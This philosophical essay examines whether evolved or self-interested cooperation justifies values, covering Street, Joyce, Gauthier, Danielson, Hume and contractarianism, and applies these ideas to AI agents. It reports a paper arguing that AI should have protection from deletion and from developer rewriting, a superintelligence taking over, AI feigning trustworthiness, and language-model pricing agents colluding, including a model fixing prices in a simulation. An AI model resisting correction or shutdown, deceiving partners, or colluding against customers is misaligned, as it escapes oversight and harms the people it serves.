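Street uses reciprocity as an example. People nearly everywhere think that being treated well is a reason to treat the other person well in return. They could have thought it was a reason to do harm, but ancestors who felt that way would have left fewer descendants. Street compares a realist who denies any relation between selection and evaluative truth to someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. They might arrive, but only by luck. Street thinks reflection can't fix this, because we can only test our value judgements against other value judgements, which selection also influenced.

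Realists who accept a relation between evolution and independent truths about value may say that knowing what they had reason to do helped our ancestors. Street replies that a judgement like "I should return this favour" can work more like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface. The judgement links a situation to a useful response, whether or not it is true. This explanation is simpler because it doesn't need independent truths about value. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga, 2015) defends the idea that our moral attitudes track moral facts, and argues that the three main objections to it are flawed.

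Street's explanation clearly fits the simulations better, whether or not it is right about people. Tit for tat returns cooperation because its code copies the other player's last move, and it spreads because this earns points. The modeller can list every factor that determines the result, and moral truth is not one of them.

Street's argument is meant to support antirealism, the view that truths about value depend on the attitudes of those who do the valuing, so Street would not conclude that nothing is valuable. But antirealism wouldn't give developers a reason to copy the simulation's winners either, because what developers ought to do would depend on their own attitudes, which did not evolve in the simulation.

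Richard Joyce's argument, in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), is about whether we are justified in making moral judgements:

1. We can explain why people make moral judgements without assuming that any of them are true.
2. If we learn that a belief came from a process that would have produced it whether or not it was true, we should stop relying on it unless we find independent support.
3. Moral judgements have no such support.
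4. So moral judgements are unjustified, though some of them might still be true.

Joyce asks us to imagine discovering that we believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo only because somebody gave us a pill that causes this belief. We should then suspend judgement until we find evidence, rather than conclude that Napoleon won. Evolved beliefs about arithmetic are different, because we can't explain why they helped our ancestors without assuming that they were true. If three lions were chasing someone and two gave up, it mattered that one was left. Joyce thinks we can explain why moral judgements were useful without assuming that they were true.

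The step most open to challenge is the claim that moral judgements have no independent support. A naturalist like Casebeer would say that moral facts are natural facts about cooperation or function, so the evolutionary explanation already includes them. Joyce replies that such facts lack the authority we expect of morality, which is supposed to bind people whether or not they care about cooperating.

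If Joyce is right about people, the same reasoning applies with more force to a value that emerged in a simulation, because we know what process produced the value and that it would have done so whether or not the value was correct. This gives us a reason to look for other support for reciprocity, but not to reject it.

### What the replies protect

In *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), David Enoch tries to explain how evolved values could match independent moral truths even if our ancestors perceived none of them. He assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection favoured judgements that helped people survive, so many of those judgements would approve of things that really are good. The goodness of survival would then explain the match without the moral truths causing the judgements or the judgements creating the moral truths.

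Critics object that Enoch assumes a moral truth to defend our knowledge of moral truths. He accepts that his explanation needs a starting assumption, and he chooses a modest one. For a simulation, though, the matching assumption would be that it is good for a strategy to earn points and be copied. A world with 500 copies of a short program seems no better than a world with five. A defender could argue that the points represent something good, such as people's welfare, but would then have to show that they do.

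Katia Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* (2014), considers two versions of the sceptic's challenge. The first is that we cannot show our moral judgements to be reliable without relying on some of them. This challenge would undermine nearly everything we believe, because we can't show that our eyesight is reliable without using our senses either. The second is that evolution has probably led us to false moral beliefs. To show that, the sceptic must compare what evolution favoured with what is actually right, which requires assuming something about what is right. Vavova argues that if the sceptic may make such assumptions, the rest of us may too.

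*Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a Harvard course handout, describes a related response. If Street's argument counts against reasons for action that are independent of our attitudes, it may also count against such reasons for belief. Many philosophers find it much harder to accept that our reasons for belief depend on our attitudes than that our reasons for action do.

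Vavova's reply seems right about how we should judge a simulation's results. When Hammond and Axelrod's agents evolve to help only their own colour, we can say that this is a bad way to treat people because we have moral views to compare it with. But her reply defends using the moral judgements we already hold, and doesn't show that a strategy's success is a reason to adopt new ones. If we approve of tit for tat's willingness to make peace, it is because we think peace is worth making, and we would think so even if tit for tat had finished last.

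### Would intelligent beings converge on the same values?

Some people expect AI systems to arrive at human-friendly values because any intelligent beings that live together will need them. *Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) compares this to convergent evolution, in which different species evolve similar traits, such as the streamlined bodies of sharks and dolphins. The paper gives the example of a rule against killing members of one's own group, since groups without it tend to die out. AI systems might inherit such norms from earlier models, which learned them from human writing and from their training, or discover them for themselves.

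Sekatskaya makes this prediction conditional on cooperation remaining mutually beneficial and on the AI's moral sense including a robust concern for humanity. These conditions are demanding, and even they may not be enough for a superintelligent system that can rewrite itself, because it could delete its moral sense and take over. Sekatskaya compares this choice to taking a "Psychopathy Pill" that would make us stop caring about babies. We would refuse the pill, even for a reward, because we care about them. An AI might refuse to delete its moral sense for the same reason, if it is a free agent and wholeheartedly identifies with its values.

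Two further conditions concern how people treat the AI. It must be free to develop its own character, without developers rewriting it against its will. It must also have legal rights, including protection from deletion and ownership of the computing resources it needs. If the AI never really adopts the values, Sekatskaya relies on a social contract between humans and AI systems, which would give both sides reasons to avoid conflict.

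The pill example shows how a value could last once an agent has it, but the same is true of bad values. A cruel agent might refuse a pill that would make it kind. So evolution or training would first have to produce the concern for humanity, and a rule against killing one's own group may not do that, because an AI's group might consist of other AI systems. If the AI came to need people less, the pressure to cooperate with them would also weaken, as in the argument that mutualism between humans and AI becomes unstable.

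Ruse and Wilson doubt that there would be much convergence, and Street's examples suggest why. Male lions kill cubs that are not theirs, and the mothers soon mate with those males. If we had evolved from animals like that, Street suggests, our considered moral views would probably be different. Sekatskaya could answer that the prediction is about highly intelligent beings, which lions are not. But humans are the only species known to have developed moral theories, so we have very little evidence either way.

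If that convergence happened anyway, whether it showed that the shared values were correct would depend on what caused it. Sekatskaya compares moral realism to mathematics, where humans, aliens and AI systems could all accept the same theorem. Their agreement would be evidence that the theorem is true, because the best explanation is that they all followed a valid proof. Sharks and dolphins also converged on a similar shape, but the best explanation is that both have to move through water. Parasites have also evolved independently many times, which shows that living off others often helps organisms survive and reproduce. If AI systems came to value reciprocity because reciprocators outlasted their rivals, their agreement would be more like the similarity between sharks and dolphins than like agreement on a theorem.

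The agreement would also count for less if the AI systems had learned their moral views from human writing. They couldn't then independently confirm those views, just as a witness can't corroborate a story he heard from another witness.

Sekatskaya's paper treats moral realism and convergent evolution as separate routes to alignment, and says that shared norms could be enough for alignment even if they are not objective in a strong sense. A more popular essay, *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, makes a similar prediction, calling cooperation the "stable attractor" in complex systems but denying that this is because cooperation is morally superior. Both could be right about how AI systems will behave without giving anyone an obligation to train them that way.

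A defender could also say that agreement among rational agents is what makes a norm correct, not just evidence that it is correct. But the conditions of the agreement would matter a great deal. In O'Connor's model, A and B already agree on their unequal shares, in the sense that nobody wants to change alone. We could rule this out by requiring that nobody knows which group they will belong to, or that everyone has equal bargaining power, but these requirements, though plausible, are moral ones.

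### Selection with an author

Nobody designed natural selection, so nobody has to justify the fact that male lions do better by killing cubs. But developers who train AI agents in a simulated society choose the payoffs, the opponents, the chance of meeting again (w) and which agents to copy. If they set w to 0.4 and the agents learn to betray each other, the developers can't excuse the result by saying that betrayal was fittest, because their own choices made it fittest.

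Animal breeding is a closer comparison than evolution in the wild. Suppose a breeder stages dog fights, breeds from the winners and eventually gets a very aggressive dog. It would be absurd to defend the dog's temperament by citing how many fights its ancestors had won. The breeder chose to stage fights, and a different contest would have produced a dog with a different temperament.

Unlike natural selection, developers can deliberately reward what they believe is right. A developer who thinks agents should be honest can take points away from those that deceive their partners, and honest agents may then win. In Street's terms, the selective pressure is now related to a moral judgement, but only because the developer made that judgement. The honest agents' victory confirms that the reward worked, but it is no more evidence that honesty is right than a pupil's answers matching an answer key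 are evidence that the key is right.

Developers would not escape this responsibility by making the simulation as realistic as they can. A realistic simulation could usefully show which values suit the conditions AI systems will face, but real conditions sometimes reward fraud, and Huxley's thief does well in a town without police. Developers would still have to explain why their systems should fit those conditions when the systems could resist them or people could change them.

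They could also set up an open-ended world where the agents' own actions determine what succeeds, as Jha and colleagues did with their self-copying programs. Although nobody would have picked the winning value in advance, somebody would have decided to use this process to set the values of a system that other people will have to live with, and those people could reasonably ask why.

Moore thought the study of evolution could help ethics in one modest way. It could help us find out which results are possible and how to bring them about, though not which would be best. A developer who already has good reason to want honest agents could similarly use a simulation to learn which rewards produce honesty and whether it lasts when some other agents lie.

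## Can self-interest supply the reason to cooperate?

A defender who can't derive an obligation from fitness can appeal to self-interest instead, arguing that agents should cooperate because they will get more of what they want. This argument needs no moral premise if the points in a game stand for whatever an agent wants. In the iterated game, the reason to cooperate comes from what the partner will do in later rounds. The philosopher David Gauthier went further in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), claiming that self-interest can justify cooperating even in a prisoner's dilemma that people play only once.

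### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

Gauthier compares two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximiser always chooses whatever has the highest expected payoff for itself, so it defects in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. A constrained maximiser cooperates with partners disposed to cooperate with it, even though exploiting them would give it a higher payoff, and defects against everyone else.

Suppose everyone can see what kind of agent everyone else is. With the standard payoffs, a straightforward maximiser earns 1 point from every partner, because nobody will cooperate with it. A constrained maximiser also earns 1 point from each straightforward maximiser, but 3 from each of its own kind. If constrained maximisers make up a share x of the population, they average 1 + 2x points, so an agent does better as a constrained maximiser unless there are no others.

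Gauthier accepted that people are not transparent. He called them "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, but not with certainty. How good must that judgement be? Suppose a constrained maximiser identifies a partner's type correctly with probability a. When two of them meet, both judge correctly with probability a² and earn 3 each. If only one is right, it cooperates while the other defects, and they average 2.5. If both are wrong, they earn 1 each. Their average is therefore

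3a² + 5a(1 − a) + (1 − a)² = 1 + 3a − a².

Against a straightforward maximiser, a constrained maximiser averages a, because it earns 1 when it judges correctly and 0 when it doesn't. The straightforward maximiser averages 5 − 4a in those meetings and 1 against its own kind. Constrained maximisation therefore pays if

x(1 + 3a − a²) + (1 − x)a > x(5 − 4a) + (1 − x).

If half the population are constrained maximisers, they must judge other players' types with more than 68 per cent accuracy to do better than straightforward maximisers. At 80 per cent accuracy they average 1.78 points and straightforward maximisers average 1.4, but at 60 per cent they average 1.52 and straightforward maximisers 1.8. Constrained maximisers need better judgement when they are rarer: 86 per cent accuracy if they are a tenth of the population, and 98 per cent if they are a hundredth.

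### From a useful disposition to a rational act

Suppose Ana is visibly a constrained maximiser, and Ben has cooperated with her for that reason. She can now get 5 points by defecting or 3 by cooperating. Gauthier originally held that if it was rational to acquire a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Parfit (2001) replies that a visible disposition to carry out threats could also be in our interests, because other people would give in. Imagine that someone with this disposition threatens to set off a bomb that would kill him and his neighbour, and the neighbour refuses to give in. It would be absurd to call setting off the bomb rational just because the disposition had been worth acquiring.

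Gauthier later revised his view to require that acting on the disposition leaves the agent better off than if the agent had never had the disposition. This rules out setting off the bomb but still allows Ana to cooperate, since she gets 3 points and would have got only 1 if Ben had not trusted her. On the view that a rational agent takes the best option available, Ana should still take the 5 points. McClennen (2009), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, attributes the constrained maximiser's advantage to the opportunities it gets rather than the choices it makes once it has them.

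Gauthier's calculation also treats everyone else's disposition as fixed. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, finds this inconsistent, because Gauthier assumes that people respond to one another when choosing whether to cooperate. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that the reasoning may apply only to a single rational agent who joins a population of simple rule-followers. This seriously limits a theory of how people should live together, but it matters less to a developer who releases one AI agent among many existing programs, at least until other developers redesign theirs in response.

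### Danielson's programs

Gauthier's definition doesn't settle whether two constrained maximisers will cooperate with each other. If each will cooperate only if it expects the other to, the definition is met whether both cooperate or both defect. Mintoff considers defining a constrained maximiser as an agent that cooperates with constrained maximisers, but this is circular. A computer program could run into the same circularity if it tried to predict its partner's move by running the partner's code, which would run the first program's code, and so on without end.

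In *Artificial Morality* (1992), Danielson built agents that had to deal with this problem. His programs, written in Prolog, could read and run each other's code before making a move. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote an approximation of Gauthier's agent that cooperates with its own copy, but some pairings with other programs still never produce a move.

Danielson's agents met only once. He did not count tit for tat as moral, because a player who cooperates for the sake of later rounds is not holding back from anything it wants. His most successful agent, the reciprocal cooperator, cooperates only if its partner's cooperation depends on its own. Unlike Gauthier's agent, it exploits partners who would cooperate anyway. Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, compares the two agents to merchants. Gauthier's merchant charges everyone a fair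 price, while Danielson's does so only for customers who bargain.

This table gives each agent's points against every type, using Axelrod's payoffs.

| | Unconditional cooperator | Defector | Gauthier's agent | Reciprocal cooperator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| **Defector** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| **Gauthier's agent** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
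| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

Danielson wanted to justify morality without assuming any moral premise. He started with agents that want only their own gain, since they are the hardest to persuade, and asked whether they do better if they constrain themselves. In the table, the two conditional agents beat the defector because they pass up chances to take 5 points from each other. A designer who wants points therefore has a reason to build in some constraint, but this leaves open whether the winner is moral.

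Gauthier called Danielson's reciprocal cooperator a "moral monster". Danielson replied by considering how a population would evolve. Unconditional cooperators can become common by chance among Gauthier's agents, as they can among tit-for-tat players, and defectors can then invade. Reciprocal cooperators prevent this by driving out the unconditional cooperators on whom defectors feed. Philipps cites Gauthier's example of a farmer who kills all the rabbits in his fields to starve the foxes, then applies the same reasoning to people, where it would mean eliminating the careless to reduce the profiteers' income. He concludes that the attempt to derive morality from rationality has failed. Danielson's reply does show that reciprocal cooperators protect a population from defectors, but the unconditional cooperators they drive out could reasonably object.

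Danielson also studied Chicken, which has the same payoff order as the snowdrift game. Philipps points out that the successful player in Chicken is a bully, who gives way to tough opponents and is tough with those who give way.

### Is it still a prisoner's dilemma?

The economist Ken Binmore also wants to base social rules on self-interest. His *Social Contract II* (1988) sets out to defend an egalitarian conclusion for agents "constrained only by rational self-interest". But he thinks Gauthier misdescribes the game. For Binmore, the payoffs already include everything a player cares about. If Ana would rather return Ben's cooperation than exploit it, her T is not above her R, and she isn't in a prisoner's dilemma. If she can visibly bind herself before the game starts, the payoff table leaves out an earlier move.

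Gauthier's idea can still be useful if we accept this. Suppose two developers each decide whether to release a defector or a version of Gauthier's agent, and the agents can read each other's code. If both choose Gauthier's agent, they get 3 points each. Any other combination gives them 1 each. Choosing Gauthier's agent is therefore never worse than choosing the defector, and it is better when the other developer also chooses Gauthier's agent. Some developers could face a choice like this, though Binmore is right that it isn't a prisoner's dilemma.

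In *Why do people cooperate?*, Binmore (2006) also doubts that people can read each other well enough. He rejects what game theorists call the "Transparent Disposition Fallacy" and remarks that any newspaper is full of successful deceit. He thinks people cooperate because most of their real dealings are repeated, and that they bring the habit into the laboratory. When the anthropologist Jean Ensminger told her Orma research assistants about a game of contributing to a common fund, they immediately called it "harambee", after village collections for projects such as schools. Villagers strictly enforce those contributions, though the game had no punishment. In other experiments, about 90 per cent of people end up contributing nothing after playing such games repeatedly with new partners.

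These results support Binmore's account of why inexperienced players cooperate. They are weaker evidence against Gauthier. He would also expect cooperation to fail in such experiments, because the players are usually anonymous and have little chance to judge each other's character.

Copies of an AI system might have another reason to cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a prisoner's dilemma between replicas, who are likely to make the same choice because they reason alike. If the two choices match with probability m, a player who treats its own choice as evidence about its partner's expects 3m points from cooperating and 5 − 4m from defecting, so cooperating is better if m is above 5/7. Critics reply that neither player's choice affects the other's, so each would still gain by defecting. Philosophers still disagree about which reasoning is correct.

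### Whose reason is it?

*Morality as Cooperation Part II* applies the self-interest argument directly to AI systems. To get the benefits of cooperating, each agent accepts a moral code, which limits how it may pursue its goals. The agents declare their codes publicly, watch for violations and punish them. The AI has its own reason to cooperate, but only as long as the code serves its goals.

A developer may want an AI to cooperate for a different reason, such as selling more copies of it, and society may have another. Suppose two construction companies use AI agents to bid for a city's road contracts. The agents learn to take turns submitting the low bid, which keeps prices high. If each agent's goal is profit for its company, each has a reason to continue. The developer also gains if it takes a share of the profits. The city's residents pay more for their roads, so they have good reason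 to want an agent that refuses to join the scheme or reports it.

That reason does not automatically become the agent's or the developer's. The city could give the companies a reason by fining them, or require developers to train agents that won't rig bids. An agent trained that way might behave well without a self-interested reason to. Showing that society would benefit from cooperative AI therefore doesn't show that a self-interested AI would cooperate.

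### When the reason runs out

David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens on different days. Each needs the other's help, but once the first has his harvest in, he has no selfish reason to help the second. The second farmer foresees this and refuses to help, so both lose their harvests. If they expect to be neighbours for many years, each has a reason to help, but that reason disappears when one is about to move away. An AI agent that cares only about its own future earnings, and knows it will be switched off on Friday, similarly has no reason to keep a promise that is due that day.

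The end can affect earlier rounds even if nobody knows exactly when it will come. If both players can work out a date after which another meeting is too unlikely to matter, cooperation unravels from that date just as it does from a known last round. But in 1982 the economist David Kreps and three colleagues showed that players who think their partner might be committed to tit for tat can have reason to cooperate until close to the end.

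Self-interest also gives less reason to cooperate when a breach could go unnoticed, as it did for the suppliers whose breaches the purchasing agent might not recognise. A self-interested AI that deals with thousands of people would have a reason to treat them differently depending on how likely they were to notice a breach.

Self-interest also stops being a reason to cooperate if one side can do without the other. Against a partner that permanently stops cooperating after a defection, cooperation pays only if w is at least (T − R)/(T − P), where P is what an agent earns once cooperation has ended. Suppose a manufacturer depends on a supplier but is building its own factory, so its P rises from 1 to 2 and then to 2.5. The minimum w rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and then to 4/5. When P reaches 3, the manufacturer loses nothing by ending the relationship, however long it might have lasted. If an AI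 stopped needing the people who depend on its cooperation, they would be in the supplier's position, and people who never had anything to offer it would have no protection from the start.

Constrained maximisation would solve the farmers' problem if they could read each other's dispositions. A farmer known to return favours would get help with his harvest even if he was moving away the following week. But the argument for becoming a constrained maximiser doesn't apply to an agent that can deceive its partners or doesn't need them.

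### Valuing cooperation for its own sake

Some economists have argued that selection can favour agents who don't calculate in this way. In a game like Hume's, the first player can refuse to trust the second, which leaves both with 1 point. If the first player trusts the second, the second can return the favour, which gives both 3, or take 5 and leave the first with nothing. A second player whose guilt at taking the 5 would outweigh the extra 2 points prefers to return the favour.

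In *Passions within Reason* (1988), Robert Frank argued that feelings like guilt can benefit the people who have them because others can partly see those feelings. Guilt makes exploitation less attractive to guilt-prone people, but if the first player can recognise them, they win trust and earn 3 points, while selfish people earn 1. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari (1992) put this kind of reasoning into an evolutionary model in which preferences determine agents' actions, actions determine material payoffs, and payoffs determine which preferences spread.

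An agent with such preferences cooperates because it wants to, so it will cooperate even in a last round or in secret. This answers the problem of conditional reasons better than Gauthier does. Selection explains how the preference became common, but the agent doesn't need to know or care about that explanation.

However, selection can reward visible, stubborn greed as well as guilt. If two people are dividing a cake and one would visibly rather have nothing than accept less than two-thirds, the other does better by accepting a third. A wide variety of reciprocal strategies can also survive evolutionary pressure, as in work by Rajiv Sethi and E. Somanathan that Danielson (2002) discusses in *Competition among cooperators*.

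### When preferences are hidden or faked

Now suppose first players can't tell who is guilt-prone. If h is the share of guilt-prone people, first players expect 3h points from trusting a stranger, so they trust when h is above 1/3. But when trusted, selfish second players earn 5 points and guilt-prone ones only 3, so guilt becomes rarer until first players stop trusting anyone.

Partial visibility may be enough to prevent this. If first players spot selfish people with probability v and trust everyone else, selfish people average 5 − 4v, which is less than 3 when v is above 1/2. Selfish people would then benefit from imitating signs of guilt such as blushing, so these signs are useful evidence only if they are hard to produce on purpose. If a perfect imitation takes k points off their payoff, selfish people get 5 − k, which is more than 3 whenever k is less than 2.

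Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull (2013) showed that moral preferences can evolve even when they are hidden, provided agents tend to be matched with others who share their preferences. Their agent, *Homo moralis*, gives some weight to its own payoff and some to the payoff it would get if its partner made the same choice. If the second weight is 0.6 and the partner cooperates, the agent values cooperating at 3 and defecting at 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6. If the partner defects, it values cooperating at 1.8 and defecting at 1, so it cooperates either way. They found that selection favours a second weight equal to r, the degree of assortment in matching. When partners meet at random, r is zero and selection favours selfishness.

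A developer could use these results as a reason to train an AI to value cooperation for its own sake, especially if partners could verify that it did. Danielson's programs were easy to verify because they were short and written to be read. A large language model's dispositions depend on billions of numbers, and nobody can reliably tell from those numbers how the model will behave in every situation. Partners can look at its past behaviour instead, but a selfish system could behave well for as long as that helped it gain their trust. Parfit similarly says that it would be best for people to appear trustworthy while remaining "really prudent".

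Even an accurate inspection would show only what the system was like on that day. A developer could let partners examine a cooperative agent, wait until they had committed, and then retrain it to exploit them. The partners would therefore also need some assurance about the developer, such as an enforceable contract.

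## What do these results imply for those who cannot pay back?

Direct reciprocity gives an agent a reason to treat its partner well because the partner can respond. Gauthier's constrained maximiser also expects something back. Babies, animals and people not yet born can offer little or nothing in return, and they can't punish anyone who harms them.

### Partners who cannot respond

In the iterated game, players have a reason not to defect because their partners can stop cooperating in response. If the partner can't stop, as a hen can't stop laying eggs for a farmer who keeps it in a tiny cage, the defector collects T in every round. With the standard payoffs and w = 0.9, the defector scores 50 points, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout. Defecting scores more at every value of w.

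Tit for tat would not exploit a partner who never retaliates, but it gains nothing from this restraint. A strategy that exploited such partners and played tit for tat with everyone else would score higher, much as Danielson's reciprocal cooperator does.

Partners who have nothing to give do even worse. A newborn can't help anyone, and in the game this looks the same as refusing to, so tit for tat would feed the baby once and then stop.

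Reputation can fill part of this gap. People benefit from being kind to babies if onlookers think better of them for it and help them later. But onlookers could just as easily ignore how people treat babies, or admire cruelty to some despised group. So the baby's protection depends on what the onlookers already value, and it disappears when nobody is watching.

### Who falls outside the bargain?

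Hume, in *Of Justice*, imagines a species of rational creatures living among us, so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thinks the laws of humanity would require "gentle usage" of these creatures, but that we would owe them no justice, and they could own nothing that we wanted for ourselves. For Hume, rules of justice get their authority from being useful to society, and they would be useless between such unequal parties. Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, calls the passage controversial and connects it with the idea that justice requires a rough equality of power.

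Hume says that this is plainly our situation with animals. He adds that Europeans' superiority over Native Americans "tempted us to imagine" that the same was true of them, and to throw off justice and even humanity. If Hume means that the Europeans misjudged how much stronger they were, then the wrong they did depended on their victims' ability to fight back, and better weapons would have made the conquest less unjust.

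Gauthier accepts a similar limit. He writes in *Morals by Agreement* that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". Whether someone is included depends on whether the other parties would gain by including them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly explains that a social contract is possible only where each individual could benefit from cooperation. Being unable to consent would not by itself leave anyone out, because the agreement in theories like Gauthier's is purely hypothetical, as Eggers points out in *A challenge to contractarianism*.

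Nussbaum (2003) begins *Beyond the Social Contract* with a passage in which Gauthier separates old people, who have paid for their care through earlier work, from disabled people whose care costs more than they could ever produce. Nussbaum then describes Sesha, a woman in her late twenties who loves music and hugs her parents but will never walk, talk or read. In social contract theories, the people who choose society's basic rules are also the people those rules are for. They consider someone like Sesha only after they have designed the main institutions.

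A defender of mutual advantage could answer that anyone might have an accident, so self-interested people would agree to pay for the care of disabled people as a kind of insurance. Nussbaum's own point that everyone depends on others in childhood, and that many of us will again in illness or old age, supports this reply. But people buy insurance before they know whether they will need it, and Sesha has needed care since birth, so she could never have offered to pay into the scheme.

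The political philosopher Brian Barry made a more general objection in *Justice as Impartiality* (1995). He argued that we expect a theory of justice to give relatively powerless people some moral basis for their claims, but a theory of mutual advantage doesn't, so it offers least to the people who most need protection. Gauthier could reply that we may still have duties of kindness towards them, as Hume thought. That is consistent, but those duties would have to come from something other than reciprocity.

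Some contractarians think the theory can include more beings than Gauthier allowed. Cohen (2016), in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, argues that it can justify equal standing for human persons in some respects, and enough standing for many animals that we must treat them decently. The theory may also allow some beings to have more standing than others. Cook (2015), in *Liberalism, Contractarianism and the Problem of Exclusion*, thinks that giving a lesser status to people who can't fully take part in an agreement does not solve the problem of their exclusion. Cook would instead include everyone we can share goals with, which covers many children and disabled people who could not negotiate a contract. This test is more attractive, but someone who cares only about points has no reason to adopt it.

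### Animals, future people and stronger AI

People who care about animals can bargain for their protection. A dog owner might refuse any agreement that allowed others to hurt the dog, and the others might accept this to get the owner's cooperation. The dog is then protected because the owner has something to offer. Pigs, which have fewer people to bargain for them, would get less protection even if they suffered just as much.

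Animals may lack basic rights even if the people agreeing on moral rules aren't motivated by self-interest. *Contractualism on animals (1)*, a set of University of Maryland lecture notes, considers people who want rules that nobody could reasonably reject. If these people are all rational agents and may not rely on prior moral beliefs about animals, they won't agree to give animals basic rights.

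People who will live in 200 years can't reward or punish us either. Gauthier tried to account for them through a chain of overlapping generations. We cooperate with our children, who will cooperate with theirs, so each generation has to leave the next one with something to bargain with. This works for harms that arrive gradually, but not for long-delayed ones. If a company saves money by burying toxic waste in containers that will leak after 200 years, nobody it deals with will be affected, nor will anyone those people deal with. Any of these people might object out of concern for their distant descendants, but that isn't reciprocity.

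Humans could be in the position of the creatures in Hume's example if a much more powerful AI no longer needed us and we could no longer switch it off or damage it. How it treated us would then depend on whatever it had in place of Hume's laws of humanity, so its developers would need to have made it care about people whether or not it got anything back.

Hume also has a hopeful account of how justice spreads. As families join into societies and societies begin to trade, people extend the rules of justice to everyone they deal with. He says this happens because the connections are useful to both sides, so if AI systems came to need people less, the process could reverse.

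### Cooperation at the customer's expense

Outsiders can also lose when the players cooperate. Suppose two shops play Axelrod's game, where charging a high price counts as cooperation and charging a low price counts as defection. Their customers gain 10 points if both prices are low and 4 if both are high. When the shops move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, their combined score rises from 2 to 6, but the total including customers falls from 12 to 10. A simulation that records only the shops' points would show this as a success.

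Learning programs can reach this outcome without anyone telling them to. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues published a study of pricing programs that used Q-learning, a method of finding by trial and error which action pays best in each situation. The programs had access to past prices but could not communicate. With two sellers, profits typically ended up 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually returned to charging more. The programs had learned to retaliate and then resume cooperating, a strategy that does well in many cooperation tournaments.

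Those programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, but language models can do it much faster. Sara Fish and two colleagues found in 2024 that pricing agents running on GPT-4 reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds. Small changes to the instructions made a large difference, and the agents charged less when reminded in their prompt that undercutting a competitor increases sales volume. In 2025 Kushal Agrawal and colleagues put language models in simulated auctions and found that sellers colluded more when they could message each other, though some models colluded more readily than others. In 2026 the company Andon Labs described a simulation in which AI models ran competing vending machines. Claude Opus 4.6, told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, recruited its competitors into fixing prices.

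These markets are all simulated. Real sellers may face more competitors, or new ones attracted by the high prices, and Calvano and colleagues found less collusion as the number of sellers grew. The studies are weak evidence about how much AI has raised real prices, but they show that an AI can be good at cooperating with other players and bad for the people they serve.

### A hundred farms and a duty to share

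Could AI agents that benefit humans survive competition with agents that don't? Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, tested this with a simulated economy of 100 farms, each run by a language model. Half grow barley and half grow hops. Each farm has a constitution, a short list of written principles that the model reads before every decision. In each round, the farms go through these steps:

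1. Each farm chooses between two kinds of seed. Some kinds yield more than others, and each farm has to find out which.
2. The program pairs every barley farm with a hops farm. Each sees its partner's constitution, and they produce beer only if both agree to trade.
3. Each farm decides how much of its beer to send to humans and how much to invest in expansion.
4. The program replaces 40 farms. A farm's chance of winning each replacement is proportional to its investment, and the new farm inherits its constitution.
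5. Each farm has a 25 per cent chance that the model will rewrite one of its ten possible principles from scratch. The model then revises the whole constitution in light of the latest round.

The humans in the game only receive beer. A farm that keeps all its beer can invest twice as much as one that sends them half, so it can expect to win twice as many new farms.

Chassang compared four starting constitutions. All of them told farms to avoid rotten seeds, which yield nothing.

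- **Altruist:** send at least half of the beer to humans.
- **Altruistic enforcer:** also refuse to trade with anyone who doesn't commit to sending at least 40 per cent.
- **Norm enforcer:** also refuse partners who aren't selective about their own partners, or who don't require those partners to be selective too, including by a rule like this one.
- **Pragmatic norm enforcer:** send half if the trading partner commits to sharing, and 30 per cent otherwise. Apply all the trading restrictions if farms sent more than 40 per cent of their beer to humans in the last round. If they sent less, require only that a partner sends something.

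Chassang ran each version ten times for 100 rounds. The table gives the averages, with alignment measured as the percentage of all beer that went to humans.

| Starting constitution | Average alignment | Beer sent to humans | Total beer | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Altruist** | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| **Altruistic enforcer** | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| **Norm enforcer** | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
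| **Pragmatic norm enforcer** | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

Norm enforcers sent humans a larger share than altruistic enforcers did, but they refused so many trades that humans received about the same amount of beer. The pragmatic version gave humans roughly a quarter more beer than either. Ten runs is a small sample, but the four constitutions ranked in the same order in ten more runs with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B.

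Alignment fell over time in every version. In the last 20 rounds, it averaged about 6 per cent for the first three constitutions. Farms rarely became openly selfish. Many kept some mention of humans but weakened the duty, made it conditional, or replaced it with notes about which seeds grew best.

The decline is this fast partly because Chassang chose high rates of replacement and rewriting to make the simulations cheaper. As one constitution passes from farm to farm, each principle has a 2.5 per cent chance per round of being completely rewritten, so it has only about an 8 per cent chance of avoiding a complete rewrite for 100 rounds.

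### Why enforcers win the first battle and lose the war

Chassang also analysed a simpler mathematical version of the game. If every farm refuses to trade with selfish farms but none checks whether its partners do the same, a farm loses nothing by dropping the rule. Farms that trade with anyone can then become common and let selfish farms in, just as unconditional cooperators let defectors into a population playing tit for tat.

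The norm enforcers' last rule closes this gap, because a farm that drops any part of the constitution loses its trading partners. Let u be the share of selfish farms and s the share of beer that enforcers send to humans. Selfish farms can trade only with each other, so they invest u on average, while enforcers invest (1 − s)(1 − u). When s is 0.5, selfish farms grow faster only if they make up more than a third of the population. A few selfish newcomers therefore die out under the replicator dynamics.

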